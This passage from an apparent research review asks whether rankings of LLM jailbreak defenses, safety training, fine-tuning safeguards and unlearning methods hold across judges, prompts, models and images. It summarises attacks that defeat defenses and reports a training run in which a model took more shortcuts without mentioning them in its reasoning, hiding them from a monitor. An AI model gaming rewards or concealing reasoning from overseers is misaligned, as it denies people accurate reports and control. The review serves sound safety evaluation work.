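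Luo and Han therefore give attacks of the same type the same number of queries, between 5 and 80. This makes the comparison fair within a type, but the ranking can still depend on that number. A service that bans users after a few suspicious prompts needs the ranking for a few attempts, while the developer of a model that anyone can query without limit needs the ranking for many.

### What the judge counts as a success

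A judge must also decide whether each answer fulfills the harmful request. The simplest judge searches for refusal phrases and counts any answer without one as a successful attack. Other judges are language models that read the request and the answer. Shen and colleagues compared the two kinds on the same answers and found almost no agreement beyond chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.07 and 0.13. The phrase-based judge reported more successful attacks against every defense.

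Measured attack success also depends on which language model judges the answers. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) kept the judging instructions fixed and changed only the judge model. The measured success rate of one optimized-text attack ranged from 6% to 88%. When the request was for help with secretly using hacked devices, one judge counted an answer about investigating a hacked cryptocurrency wallet as a success.

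A biased judge need not change the order of defenses, though. Let a be the true attack success rate, f the share of failed attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes, and m the share of real successes that it misses. The measured rate is then

$$a(1-m) + (1-a)f = f + a(1-m-f).$$

If f and m are the same for every defense, and their sum is below 1, a higher true rate always gives a higher measured rate, so the ranking is right even if the measured rates are badly wrong. The order can change only if the judge's error rates differ between defenses.

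Such differences are plausible because defenses produce different kinds of responses. An output filter returns a standard refusal that any judge recognizes. Paraphrasing can lead a model to answer a harmless version of the question, which a phrase-based judge counts as a successful attack. Suppose the true attack success rate is 10% under paraphrasing and 12% under an output filter, and the judge misses a tenth of real successes under both. If it also counts 10% of failed attacks as successes under paraphrasing but only 2% under the filter, the measured rates are 18% and 13%, and paraphrasing ranks below the filter even though it is the better defense.

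Niloy and Rahaman saw this kind of reversal among models. Llama 3.1 8B was the most vulnerable of seven models under their phrase-based judge, with an attack success rate of 40.8%, but had the second-lowest rate, 18.4%, under a language-model judge. Tau between the two model rankings is 0.39. The language-model judge's ranking is uncertain too, because the judge counted partly harmful answers as successes and nobody had yet fully checked it against human labels.

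Luo and Han checked four judges against their own labels and chose the HarmBench judge, which was right on 90% of the sampled answers from defended models. The remaining errors could still reorder defenses that are only a few points apart.

Davis and colleagues propose a steadier way to judge whether an attack succeeded. A language model is given only the answer and reconstructs the request it would fulfill. A language model then compares this reconstruction with five similar decoy requests, one at a time, and picks whichever matches the original request, or neither. The attack counts as successful if the reconstruction is picked in most comparisons. On the attack where judge models had differed by 82 points, this method reduced the spread to 12. The method misses some real successes, especially when an answer is incomplete, so it could favor a defense that makes harmful answers vaguer without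 stopping them.

### Combinations of defenses

A ranking of single defenses doesn't show which pair to deploy, because defenses fail against different attacks and a weak one can still add protection to another. Luo and Han score each defense by its average percentage reduction in attack success rate. The perplexity filter scores 19% alone and Prompt Guard 2 scores 54%, but together they score 70%, because the filter stops the optimized text that Prompt Guard 2 misses.

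They recommend three combinations. The most secure has two input filters, a safety reminder and three output filters. The second drops the reminder and one output filter to preserve answer quality. The lightest uses just Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard on the input. The table shows the average reduction in attack success on the models used to select the combinations and on two newer models.

| Combination | Vicuna and GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Added delay |
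|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most secure | 97.4% | 100.0% | 96.3% | 2.2 s |
| Preserves quality | 94.6% | 92.3% | 96.1% | 0.5 s |
| Lightest | 86.7% | 90.4% | 84.8% | none |

The three combinations of defenses rank in the same order on the newer models, with a new set of harmful requests. This is encouraging, although there are only six possible orders and the top two combinations are nearly tied on Gemini. Luo and Han did not test the single defenses on the newer models, so it is unknown whether the order of the single defenses holds there too.

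Averaging also hides a large difference on GPT-5.4-mini, where the second and third combinations appear only two points apart. One attack succeeded on only 4 of 200 requests without a defense, so a single remaining success counts as a quarter of that attack's strength. In plain success rates, attacks succeeded an average of 0.3% of the time against the quality-preserving combination and 4.4% against the lightest, where nearly all the successes came from prompts written by another model. On Gemini, such prompts still succeeded 57% of the time against the lightest combination.

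### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Many of these comparisons reuse attacks prepared in advance. Luo and Han chose their five attacks for how well they worked on undefended models, and they acknowledge that this could miss attacks aimed at particular defenses. Researchers who adapted their attacks to each published defense have broken most of the defenses they tried, including many with reported attack success rates near zero.

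Wang and colleagues' grid shows that a ranking of defenses can become uninformative when the attacker adapts to the system's responses. They tested one multi-turn attack with fixed prompts and another that adapts during the conversation. On Llama 3, the fixed attack succeeded between 11% and 23% of the time against every defense except SmoothLLM, while the adaptive attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against 11 of the 13 configurations. GradientCuff did best, holding the adaptive attack to a 64% success rate, but on Vicuna that rate was 93%, and the rates for all 13 defenses were between 90% and 99%. With 100 requests per defense, most of the differences on Vicuna are within the noise, so a developer would have little reason to prefer the top-ranked defense.

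## Does the order of refusal and safety training methods hold?

Safety training builds caution into a model's weights, so it remains even when someone runs the model without filters. How these methods rank depends strongly on what researchers measure. Switching to new test prompts changes the ranking less, but two methods that look almost equal on familiar prompts can perform very differently on unfamiliar ones. Safeguards meant to withstand further fine-tuning can hardly be ranked, because well-tuned attacks defeat nearly all of them.

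### Ways to train safety into the weights

Developers fine-tune models on refusal examples or on preference pairs with a safe and an unsafe answer. They also use adversarial training, which attacks the model during training and teaches it to behave well despite the attack. The attack can be a jailbreak prompt, a disturbance added to the model's internal activations, or a simulated round of harmful fine-tuning. Other methods change the activations directly. Representation noising (RepNoise) pushes the activations for harmful text toward random noise, much as RMU does in unlearning, and circuit breakers disrupt the activations that lead to a harmful answer.

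### A different winner on each axis

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-7B with PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO on a mixture of general instructions and safety data. A much larger Llama model then compared most of the answers with reference answers. The safety score combines harmlessness, refusal of harmful requests and willingness to answer harmless ones. Proactivity measures whether a refusal explains the danger or suggests a safe alternative. Diversity measures how much 16 answers to the same prompt differ.

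The table ranks the methods from best to worst on prompts like those used in training and on two sets of prompts from other sources. The last column gives Kendall's tau between the ranking on the training-like prompts and the ranking on each other set.

| Axis | Familiar prompts | New set 1 | New set 2 | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | KTO, PPO = ORPO, DPO | KTO, DPO, ORPO, PPO | KTO, DPO, ORPO, PPO | 0.18, 0.18 |
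| Safety | DPO, KTO, PPO, ORPO | DPO, PPO, KTO, ORPO | PPO, DPO, KTO, ORPO | 0.67, 0.33 |
| Conciseness | PPO, ORPO, DPO, KTO | PPO, ORPO, KTO, DPO | PPO, ORPO, KTO, DPO | 0.67, 0.67 |
| Proactivity | DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO | DPO, PPO, KTO, ORPO | DPO, PPO, KTO, ORPO | 0.33, 0.33 |
| Diversity | ORPO, PPO, DPO, KTO | ORPO, PPO, DPO, KTO | ORPO, PPO, KTO, DPO | 1.00, 0.67 |

In all three test sets, KTO ranks first on factuality, PPO on conciseness, DPO on proactivity and ORPO on diversity. Tau averages 0.50 between familiar and new prompts on the same axis, but −0.14 between two axes on the familiar prompts. The order therefore depends more on the axis than on the prompts. Some of the gaps between methods are also tiny. On familiar prompts, the four factuality scores are within 3.2 points of each other, and lowering the sampling temperature, which makes answers less random, moves ORPO into first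 place. On a further test, summarizing Reddit posts, all four score within a point of each other on both factuality and conciseness.

In Janiak and colleagues' results, PPO scores slightly higher than DPO on the second new set, although they write that DPO is the safest method throughout. One of their tables also lists DPO's safety score on familiar prompts as 96.6%, which would put KTO first there. The order above instead uses about 98.6%, the score implied by the error rates in their other tables.

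The gaps between methods change much more than their order. The next table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to a harmful request. It includes the SFT model, which was trained without safety data, and best-of-16, which draws 16 answers from the SFT model and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest.

| Method | Familiar prompts | New set 1 | New set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
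| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| Best-of-16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| SFT, no safety data | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |

KTO is 1.2 points better than PPO on familiar prompts, but 11 points worse on the first new set and 32 points worse on the second. Two of the four methods answer roughly a third or more of the harmful requests in the last column, yet all four would seem to work to a developer who tested only on prompts like the training data.

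Janiak and colleagues suggest that ORPO generalizes poorly because its loss includes the SFT loss. If so, training on refusal examples alone might also generalize poorly, since it relies on the same kind of imitation. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because the SFT model wasn't trained on refusal examples. ORPO's settings could also explain its poor generalization. The only setting Janiak and colleagues tuned was PPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model.

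The judge is less of a concern on safety, where it agreed with human annotators 98.4% of the time. Its proactivity judgments are less certain because agreement was 84.8%, and the same Llama model also wrote the reference answers for the new harmful prompts, although people reviewed and corrected them.

A more serious limit is that all of these results come from one base model, released in 2023. In unlearning, changing the base model was enough to change which method performed best. The comparison of staged with standard DPO covers three model sizes, but only those two methods and one model family. These comparisons give almost no evidence on whether the order holds across base models for ordinary refusal training.

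### Best-of-N near the top and near the bottom

Best-of-16 did badly in that experiment, but in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) found that best-of-N came first on safety. They compared it with PPO, GRPO and DPO by how much reward each method gained for a given distance from the starting model, measured as KL divergence. They also calculated the largest gain any method could achieve.

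The calculation starts from the formula for the best possible model, π*, that also underlies DPO:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x),$$

where Z(x) is the factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Averaging the left side over answers from π* gives KL(π*‖π_ref), and averaging it over answers from π_ref gives −KL(π_ref‖π*). Subtracting the second average from the first removes Z(x) and leaves

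$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r] = \beta\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi^*)\right].$$

Repeating this for many values of β traces the highest possible reward at each distance. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated that curve from the starting model's answers alone, before any training. The curve is useful for ranking methods because how far a method falls below it doesn't depend on which other methods are compared.

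Best-of-N came close to the limit at every distance, both for safety on Zephyr 7B and for summaries on Pythia 1B. PPO, GRPO and DPO stayed well below it, even after an extensive search over settings. If the rankings were random, the same one of the four methods would come first in both experiments a quarter of the time, but earlier theory gave reasons to expect best-of-N to do well.

The two safety results are compatible because they reward different things. Keeping the best of N answers moves a model by at most

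$$\mathrm{KL} \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

which is 1.8 for N = 16. Janiak and colleagues let PPO move by up to 6, and best-of-N would need about 1,100 answers per prompt to go that far. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used up to 10,000. They also scored each model with the reward that best-of-N uses to pick its answers, while Janiak and colleagues used a separate judge. So best-of-N ranks first if distance from the starting model is the scarce resource, and far lower if computing time is. Few companies could afford to write thousands of answers and deliver one.

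### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Training can also change what a score can detect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts, or ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

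The penalized version would rank as safer under a monitor that reads the reasoning, but as worse by a count of hidden shortcuts. This is harder to correct than a poor choice of weights, because rescoring the same reasoning by another rule wouldn't reveal shortcuts the model never mentioned. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

### Safeguards that should survive fine-tuning

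Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, and a short run on harmful examples often removes its refusals. Several research groups have tried to build safeguards that withstand this. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, which simulates such attacks during training, and called it the first method to prove robust under its tests, which covered 28 attacks and up to 5,000 training steps. RepNoise had looked similarly strong, since the protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples.

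Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the evaluations of RepNoise and TAR with almost no changes. For RepNoise, they kept the original model, code, data and settings and only shuffled the training examples. At two of the learning rates, the worst of five shuffled runs left the protected model almost as harmful as one without the safeguard. Attacks run with different random seeds also defeated TAR. Changing the training software, the attack's settings or the format of the test prompts could also alter the results drastically.

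The original RepNoise result was within the range of the repeated runs, so it was an accurate report of one run. But an attacker can train several times and keep the most harmful model. Suppose safeguard A leaves an average harmfulness of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs, and safeguard B leaves 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the runs follow a normal distribution, the most harmful of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, which gives 0.32 for A and 0.37 for B. Averaging over seeds, the usual remedy for noise, would therefore favor B, although A is the better safeguard against this attacker.

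Comparing published results doesn't solve the problem, because papers test against different attacks. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) lists differences in models, data, batch sizes and other settings, and calls comparison across papers challenging. A safeguard can withstand thousands of steps in one paper and fail within a few hundred in another only because the second attack used a better learning rate.

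### Seven safeguards on three base models

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested safeguards under shared conditions in *TamperBench*. They tuned every attack separately on every model and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, by no more than a tenth. All 21 open models in their main comparison, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with published safeguards, exceeded 0.74 on a harmfulness scale of 0 to 1 under at least one attack.

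They then applied seven safeguards to Llama 3 8B, its instruction-tuned version and Qwen3 8B, using the settings from the original papers. On the instruction-tuned Llama and on Qwen, four of the seven changed average harmfulness under malicious attacks by no more than 0.04. TAR lowered harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on the instruction-tuned Llama but had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy to between 7% and 9%, about what guessing would give, and harmfulness after an attack was still at least 0.70.

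This is closer to a shared failure than to a ranking, because the gaps are so small that a new seed or another harmfulness test could easily reorder the safeguards. Across the attacked models, the increase in harmfulness on the main test had correlations of only 0.54 to 0.71 with the increases on three other tests. If the scores are roughly normal, the main test and one of the others would rank a quarter to a third of all pairs of models in opposite order.

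Differences were clearer against a much weaker attack. After Hossain and colleagues tuned a safeguard called Booster, it lowered harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama 3 8B. Against the full attack, harmfulness still ended at 0.82 or higher with every version of the safeguards they tuned. A safeguard's value depends on both the base model and the attacker's effort, and a ranking made with a weak attack is poor evidence of how safeguards would perform against a determined attacker.

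The ranking also depends on the kind of fine-tuning. When harmless fine-tuning eroded safety by accident, a published safeguard called CRL reduced the harm from 0.35 to 0.26, but it made no difference against malicious fine-tuning. A company worried about careless customers could reasonably rank CRL above no safeguard, but the two would tie for a company worried about deliberate misuse.

Even ordinary post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, has no consistent effect on how harmful a model is after an attack. In the Qwen3 family, assistant models were usually less harmful than their base models, with harmfulness scores of 0.76 against 0.84 at 4 billion parameters. In the Llama 3 family, assistant models tended to be more harmful, clearly at 1 billion parameters and only slightly at 3 and 8 billion. The Llama assistants refused about as often as their base models but scored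 higher because they gave better answers to harmful requests, so a change in general ability can look like a change in safety.

Larger models were no more resistant to attack in a small test. Under one attack, Llama 3 70B reached 0.93 and the 8B version 0.83, while Qwen3 32B reached 0.86 and Qwen3 8B 0.81. Hossain and colleagues didn't apply the safeguards at these sizes, so they didn't test whether adversarial training becomes more useful as models grow.

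### Rankings of models are steadier

Fine-tuning can also unintentionally cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause this, and measured eight kinds of bad behavior before and after. A model's susceptibility is the increase in bad behavior as a share of the largest possible increase, so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result.

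| Model | All behaviors | Deception | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.116 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.173 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

The average Spearman correlation between rankings from pairs of datasets was 0.80, and the lowest was 0.33, between a mathematics dataset and a medical one. Two judge models put the eight models in the same overall order. Changing the cutoffs for what counts as coherent or misaligned never moved a model by more than one place.

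The wide range of scores explains much of this stability. The top model scored more than 0.5 above the bottom one, whereas most of the safeguards in *TamperBench* scored within 0.04 of no safeguard. The middle four models also have similar scores. If the top two and bottom two models never moved and the middle four were ordered randomly each time, the average correlation would be 1 − 10/84, or 0.88. The observed 0.80 is lower, so it is not evidence that the order of the middle four is reliable.

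The choice of behavior again changes the order more than most other choices. Gemma 3 4B ranks third in susceptibility to deception but seventh for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The rankings for the two behaviors correlate at only 0.31.

The ranking also depends on how Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned the models. They trained each model once per dataset, using LoRA. LoRA left part of Qwen3.8 27B's unusual architecture untouched, which may be why the model barely changed. The ranking also can't be attributed to any particular safety method, because they used the models as their developers had released them. Gemma 4 31B may be resistant because of its safety training, its original data or some other difference from the older Gemma models.

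## Does an order found on text carry over to images and sound?

Many models now take images or sound as input, and some produce them, but researchers developed and ranked most alignment methods on text. Developers often rely on the effects carrying over to images and sound. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), for example, describes a multimodal model whose DPO training used no multimodal data.

"Carrying over" can mean several things. A developer may use the same algorithm to train another kind of model, such as an image generator. A safeguard built for text may face a harmful request hidden in a picture. A user may show a photo to a model that has unlearned a person's details in text. The evidence is thin in all three cases. Unlearning is the only case where a study directly compares the order of methods on text with their order on text and images together, and that study's result depends on a single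 method.

### DPO and GRPO in an image generator

*Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (Tong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with GRPO on Janus-Pro, which produces an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model produces text. Both algorithms therefore apply almost unchanged. They used the same 5,600 prompts and reward models. GRPO learned from the scores of four images per prompt, and DPO learned from the best and worst of four. The table gives average scores on detailed prompts like those used in training, and on short prompts of the form "a photo of ...".

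| Reward model | Detailed, GRPO | Detailed, DPO | Short, GRPO | Short, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 38.6 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| HPS | 50.5 | 53.9 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| ImageReward | 49.8 | 55.7 | 79.3 | 77.7 |
| UnifiedReward | 48.0 | 53.9 | 81.0 | 80.0 |
| Fine-tuned ORM | 53.1 | 55.1 | – | – |
| The detailed test's own metrics | 50.0 | 57.8 | 79.4 | 78.9 |

DPO beats GRPO on detailed prompts with every reward model, by 5 points on average. GRPO wins on short prompts every time, but by only 1.25 points on average. That lead also depends on how the benchmark weights its six parts, because GRPO is 4 to 19 points better at counting and placing objects, while DPO is better at colors and at drawing two objects together. A developer who mainly needs the right colors would choose DPO for either kind of prompt.

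Neither method was convincingly ahead on text in the 17-way comparison by Spangher and colleagues, so there is no clear text order to compare with this one. Even if there were, the order of two methods would match half the time by chance.

The result may not hold for other image generators either. Many of them are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) cites an argument that GRPO is better suited to models built on discrete tokens, like Janus-Pro, than to models that work in continuous steps.

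### Preference optimization in a model that reads images

In *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues at Apple (2024) worked with LLaVA 1.6 7B, a language model connected to an image encoder. They wanted it to hallucinate less, meaning to stop describing things that aren't in the picture. All the trained models in the table used images and prompts from the POVID dataset. SLiC is another pairwise method, and RLOO is a form of REINFORCE that compares each answer with the average of the other answers to the same prompt.

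| Method | Is the object there? (POPE) | Hallucination (MMHALBench-V) | Open questions (LLaVABench) | Knowledge and reasoning (MMVet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 86.4 | 2.75 | 80.9 | 43.9 |
| DPO | 88.1 | 3.07 | 78.6 | 40.6 |
| Online DPO | 86.5 | 2.94 | 82.6 | 43.3 |
| IPO | 87.6 | 3.11 | 82.3 | 44.0 |
| SLiC | 88.3 | 3.15 | 82.0 | 41.5 |
| PPO | 87.5 | 3.09 | 80.2 | 40.5 |
| RLOO | 87.2 | 2.72 | 78.7 | 42.3 |

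SLiC does best on both hallucination tests, online DPO on open questions, and IPO on knowledge. Many of the gaps between methods are small compared with the noise. The untrained model's score on open questions is 80.9 in most of the paper's tables but 79.0 in one.

Four of these methods have counterparts in Spangher's study, if RLOO is matched with REINFORCE with baseline. On text dialogue, DPO and REINFORCE tied for first, followed by PPO and then IPO. That order has a tau-b of −0.18 with the order on POPE and −0.91 with the order on LLaVABench. If online DPO, which is closer to Spangher's version, replaces ordinary DPO, the values become −0.91 for POPE and −0.18 for LLaVABench. Even −0.91 is weak evidence, because a random order of four methods would reverse all five untied pairs one time in twelve.

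The evidence for a difference is stronger for reinforcement learning. Amirloo and colleagues note that text researchers often consider it more promising than DPO, but neither PPO nor RLOO reliably beat DPO in their experiments. The preference data may be the reason. GPT-4V made POVID's rejected answers by inserting mistakes into good ones. A reward model trained on these pairs picked the better answer 99% of the time on new POVID pairs, but only 34% of the time on RLHF-V, where people had corrected a model's mistakes. It had probably learned to recognize unedited answers. Reinforcement learning with this reward model was unstable and the answers collapsed, while DPO, which needs no separate reward model, improved hallucination scores when trained on the same data. *DA-DPO* (2026) also warns that multimodal reward models are easy to exploit.

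Tuning is another possible reason. Amirloo and colleagues searched over learning rates, batch sizes and β for the DPO family but describe no comparable search for PPO and RLOO.

The choice of data also affects whether DPO benefits from collecting new answers during training, as online DPO does. On text, online versions generally do better than offline ones, according to *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026). In the Apple experiments, online DPO beat ordinary DPO on seven of eight tests with the RLHF-V data, but on only four of eight with POVID.

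Some of the measures are unreliable too. Amirloo and colleagues checked 100 answers that POPE had marked wrong and found that the official answer was wrong or disputable in about 20 cases. The original MMHALBench uses a judge that never receives the picture, and under that judge online DPO on POVID scored below the untrained model, 2.88 against 2.95. When the judge received the picture, online DPO scored above the untrained model, 2.94 against 2.75.

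### Text safeguards and image attacks

A typical vision-language model has an encoder that turns an image into vectors and a layer that maps them into the space the language model uses for words. Safety training usually covers only text (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025, *OmniSafeBench-MM*), so a model can comply with a harmful request in an image even if it would refuse the same request in text.

Text training may still help with images, because the same language model processes both. Chakraborty and colleagues reported in 2024 that unlearning harmful behavior in text alone was enough to make vision-language models safer. In *CLEAR*, Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues (2024) object that this work measured whether models suppress harmful answers, not whether they forget particular facts. Both could be right, since a general tendency to refuse may carry over to images more easily than the forgetting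 of facts about one person.

Jia and colleagues tested 13 run-time defenses on GPT-4o. The table shows attack success rates for eight of them. The collage attack surrounds the request with distracting pictures, the typed attack writes it inside an image, the coded attack encrypts it, and the split attack divides it between image and text.

| Defense | Collage | Typed | Coded | Split | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
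| None | 23.0% | 9.7% | 56.6% | 12.9% | 25.5% |
| QGuard, input | 18.7% | 2.6% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| MLLM-Protector, output | 14.9% | 4.6% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| AdaShield-S, reminder | 9.1% | 1.3% | 37.9% | 1.4% | 12.4% |
| Llama Guard 3, output | 18.4% | 8.5% | 19.9% | 7.6% | 13.6% |
| JailGuard, input | 3.1% | 9.1% | 56.1% | 10.1% | 19.6% |
| GuardReasoner-VL, input | 19.1% | 8.5% | 55.6% | 3.0% | 21.5% |
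| Llama Guard 4, input | 21.6% | 9.4% | 55.7% | 1.3% | 22.0% |
| ShieldLM, output | 21.1% | 9.1% | 56.3% | 7.2% | 23.4% |

The order of the defenses depends heavily on the attack, as it does on text. Across all 13 defenses, tau between the rankings under two attacks averages 0.24 and ranges from −0.15 to 0.52, compared with an average of 0.40 in Luo and Han's text experiments. Part of the disagreement is noise, because many of the scores on the typed attack are within a point or two of the score with no defense.

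Only GuardReasoner and Llama Guard also appear in the text comparison by Wang and colleagues, though in different versions. On text, GuardReasoner's input filter let through fewer attacks than either Llama Guard filter. On images, it did about as well as Llama Guard's input filter and much worse than the output filter. Three related defenses are too few for a meaningful tau, and the protected model and the attacks also differed between the two comparisons. No study seems to have tested the same defenses on the same requests in both text and images, though the experiment would take fairly few resources.

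Results for output filters are mixed, although they ought to carry over best because the model's answer is text whatever the input was. Llama Guard 3 cut the coded attack's success rate from 56.6% to 19.9%, but ShieldLM hardly changed it. Jia and colleagues nevertheless describe both filters as consistently effective.

They also tested VLGuard, which fine-tunes a model on safe and unsafe examples that include images. On an older LLaVA model, it reduced the split attack's success rate from about 20% to 1.2%. There was no version trained only on text for comparison, so the result doesn't show how much the images contributed.

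There is even less evidence for sound. No study appears to compare defenses directly on text and on speech. *Omni-UBench* (2026) could support such a comparison, because it provides a benchmark for guardrails that accept several kinds of input, with 22 variants of jailbreak attacks.

### The same unlearning methods on text and on pictures

*CLEAR* adds 3,770 computer-generated pictures to TOFU's data on invented authors. Dontsov and colleagues ran the same unlearning methods on text-only models and on a LLaVA model they trained on both the pictures and the text. The table shows how much information each model retained about the authors it was meant to forget, so lower is better. An asterisk marks a model that also lost nearly everything it was meant to keep.

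| Method | Text, Llama 2 7B | Text, Mistral 7B | Text and images, LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.42 | – | 0.35 |
| LLMU | 0.01* | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| IDK | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| DPO | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| SCRUB | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Further training on retained data | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| RMU | 0.59 | 0.00* | 0.00* |

DPO here trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer, and LLMU combines training on such answers with gradient ascent. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to match the original's outputs on retained data and differ from them on the rest.

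Dontsov and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of about 0.7 between the text and multimodal rankings. The published scores for Llama 2, the language model inside this LLaVA, give a Spearman correlation of −0.27 and a tau-b of −0.15. These are negative because of RMU, which ranks last on text but first on LLaVA, and it ranks first there only because it wrecks the model. Without RMU, tau-b is 0.36. With Mistral as the text model, RMU collapses in both settings and tau-b for all six methods is 0.60. Tau for random orders of six methods has a standard deviation of about 0.35, so none of these values is strong evidence about whether the order carries over.

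The six methods also used the same training settings, and three of them left the forgetting score on Llama 2 unchanged. Because half the methods had no measurable effect, this text ranking is a weak test of whether rankings carry over.

The comparison with images alone is just as fragile. It uses a small face-recognition network and a version of SCRUB adapted for faces. For the five methods tested, tau with the LLaVA ranking is 0.20, but it rises to 0.80 if the original SCRUB replaces the adapted version.

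Changing the base model can change the order even when the modality stays the same. Dontsov and colleagues also unlearned text and images together on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model. Four methods preserved the retained knowledge on both Qwen and LLaVA, and the two models' rankings of those methods have a tau of −0.33. Two random rankings of four methods would disagree at least that much 38% of the time, but some reversals between a text model and a multimodal one may still come from the change of base model rather than from the images.

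### Whether forgetting in text reaches the picture

Dontsov and colleagues trained LLaVA to forget people using text alone, pictures alone, or both, and tested each version with pictures. Before this training, the model scored 0.35, and a reference model never trained on those people scored 0.19.

| Method | Unlearned from text | From images | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.00* |
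| SCRUB | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Further training on retained data | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| IDK | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| LLMU | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| DPO | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Of these six, only NPO made the model forget faces after training on text alone. DPO did worst with text and best with images, and the rank correlation (tau-b) between the text and image results is −0.28. A likely reason is that text training leaves the link between a face and a name largely intact.

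These numbers may be unreliable. For three methods, including NPO, the paper's tables give conflicting results for training on both text and images. In one table GradDiff destroys all retained knowledge, and in another it leaves the model almost unchanged. *MMUnlearner* (2025) found results on this benchmark too unstable to be decisive. *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that small changes in learning rate or batch size often made the model collapse.

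*Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark of 500 invented people, with questions about them asked with and without a photo. It compares unlearning by gradient ascent on text alone with gradient ascent on text and photos. On multiple-choice questions with a photo, training with photos removed more knowledge. When the model had to write an answer or fill in a blank, training on text alone removed more, even if the question came with a photo, but it also damaged more of what the model should have kept. So whether unlearning on text carries over to questions with photos depends partly on the form of the question.

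The order of methods was steadier on this benchmark. Liu and colleagues tested five methods on two vision-language models, with three sizes of forget set. Gradient ascent and GradDiff removed the most on multiple-choice questions in five of the six setups, and a simple instruction not to reveal private details came last or tied for last in all six. GradDiff always removed more target knowledge than NPO and preserved less of the rest, as it did in the text comparison by Dorna and colleagues. But the studies share only those two methods, so the agreement could be a coincidence.

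### Erasing concepts from image generators

Unlearning in an image generator means removing its ability to draw something, such as a dog or a painter's style. In *UnlearnCanvas*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on pictures of 20 objects in 60 styles and then tested nine unlearning methods. None of them appears in the text rankings, so we cannot compute a tau between text and images.

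The scores show whether the effect of the scoring rule carries over to images. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports results for removing objects, using a classifier to measure how often the unwanted object is gone and how often the model still draws other objects and styles correctly.

| Method | Object gone | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Average |
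|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 94.3% | 39.4% | 34.7% | 56.1% |
| ESD | 92.2% | 55.8% | 44.2% | 64.1% |
| SalUn | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% | 94.3% |
| EDiff | 86.7% | 94.0% | 48.5% | 76.4% |
| SHS | 80.7% | 81.2% | 68.0% | 76.6% |
| SPM | 71.3% | 90.8% | 81.7% | 81.2% |
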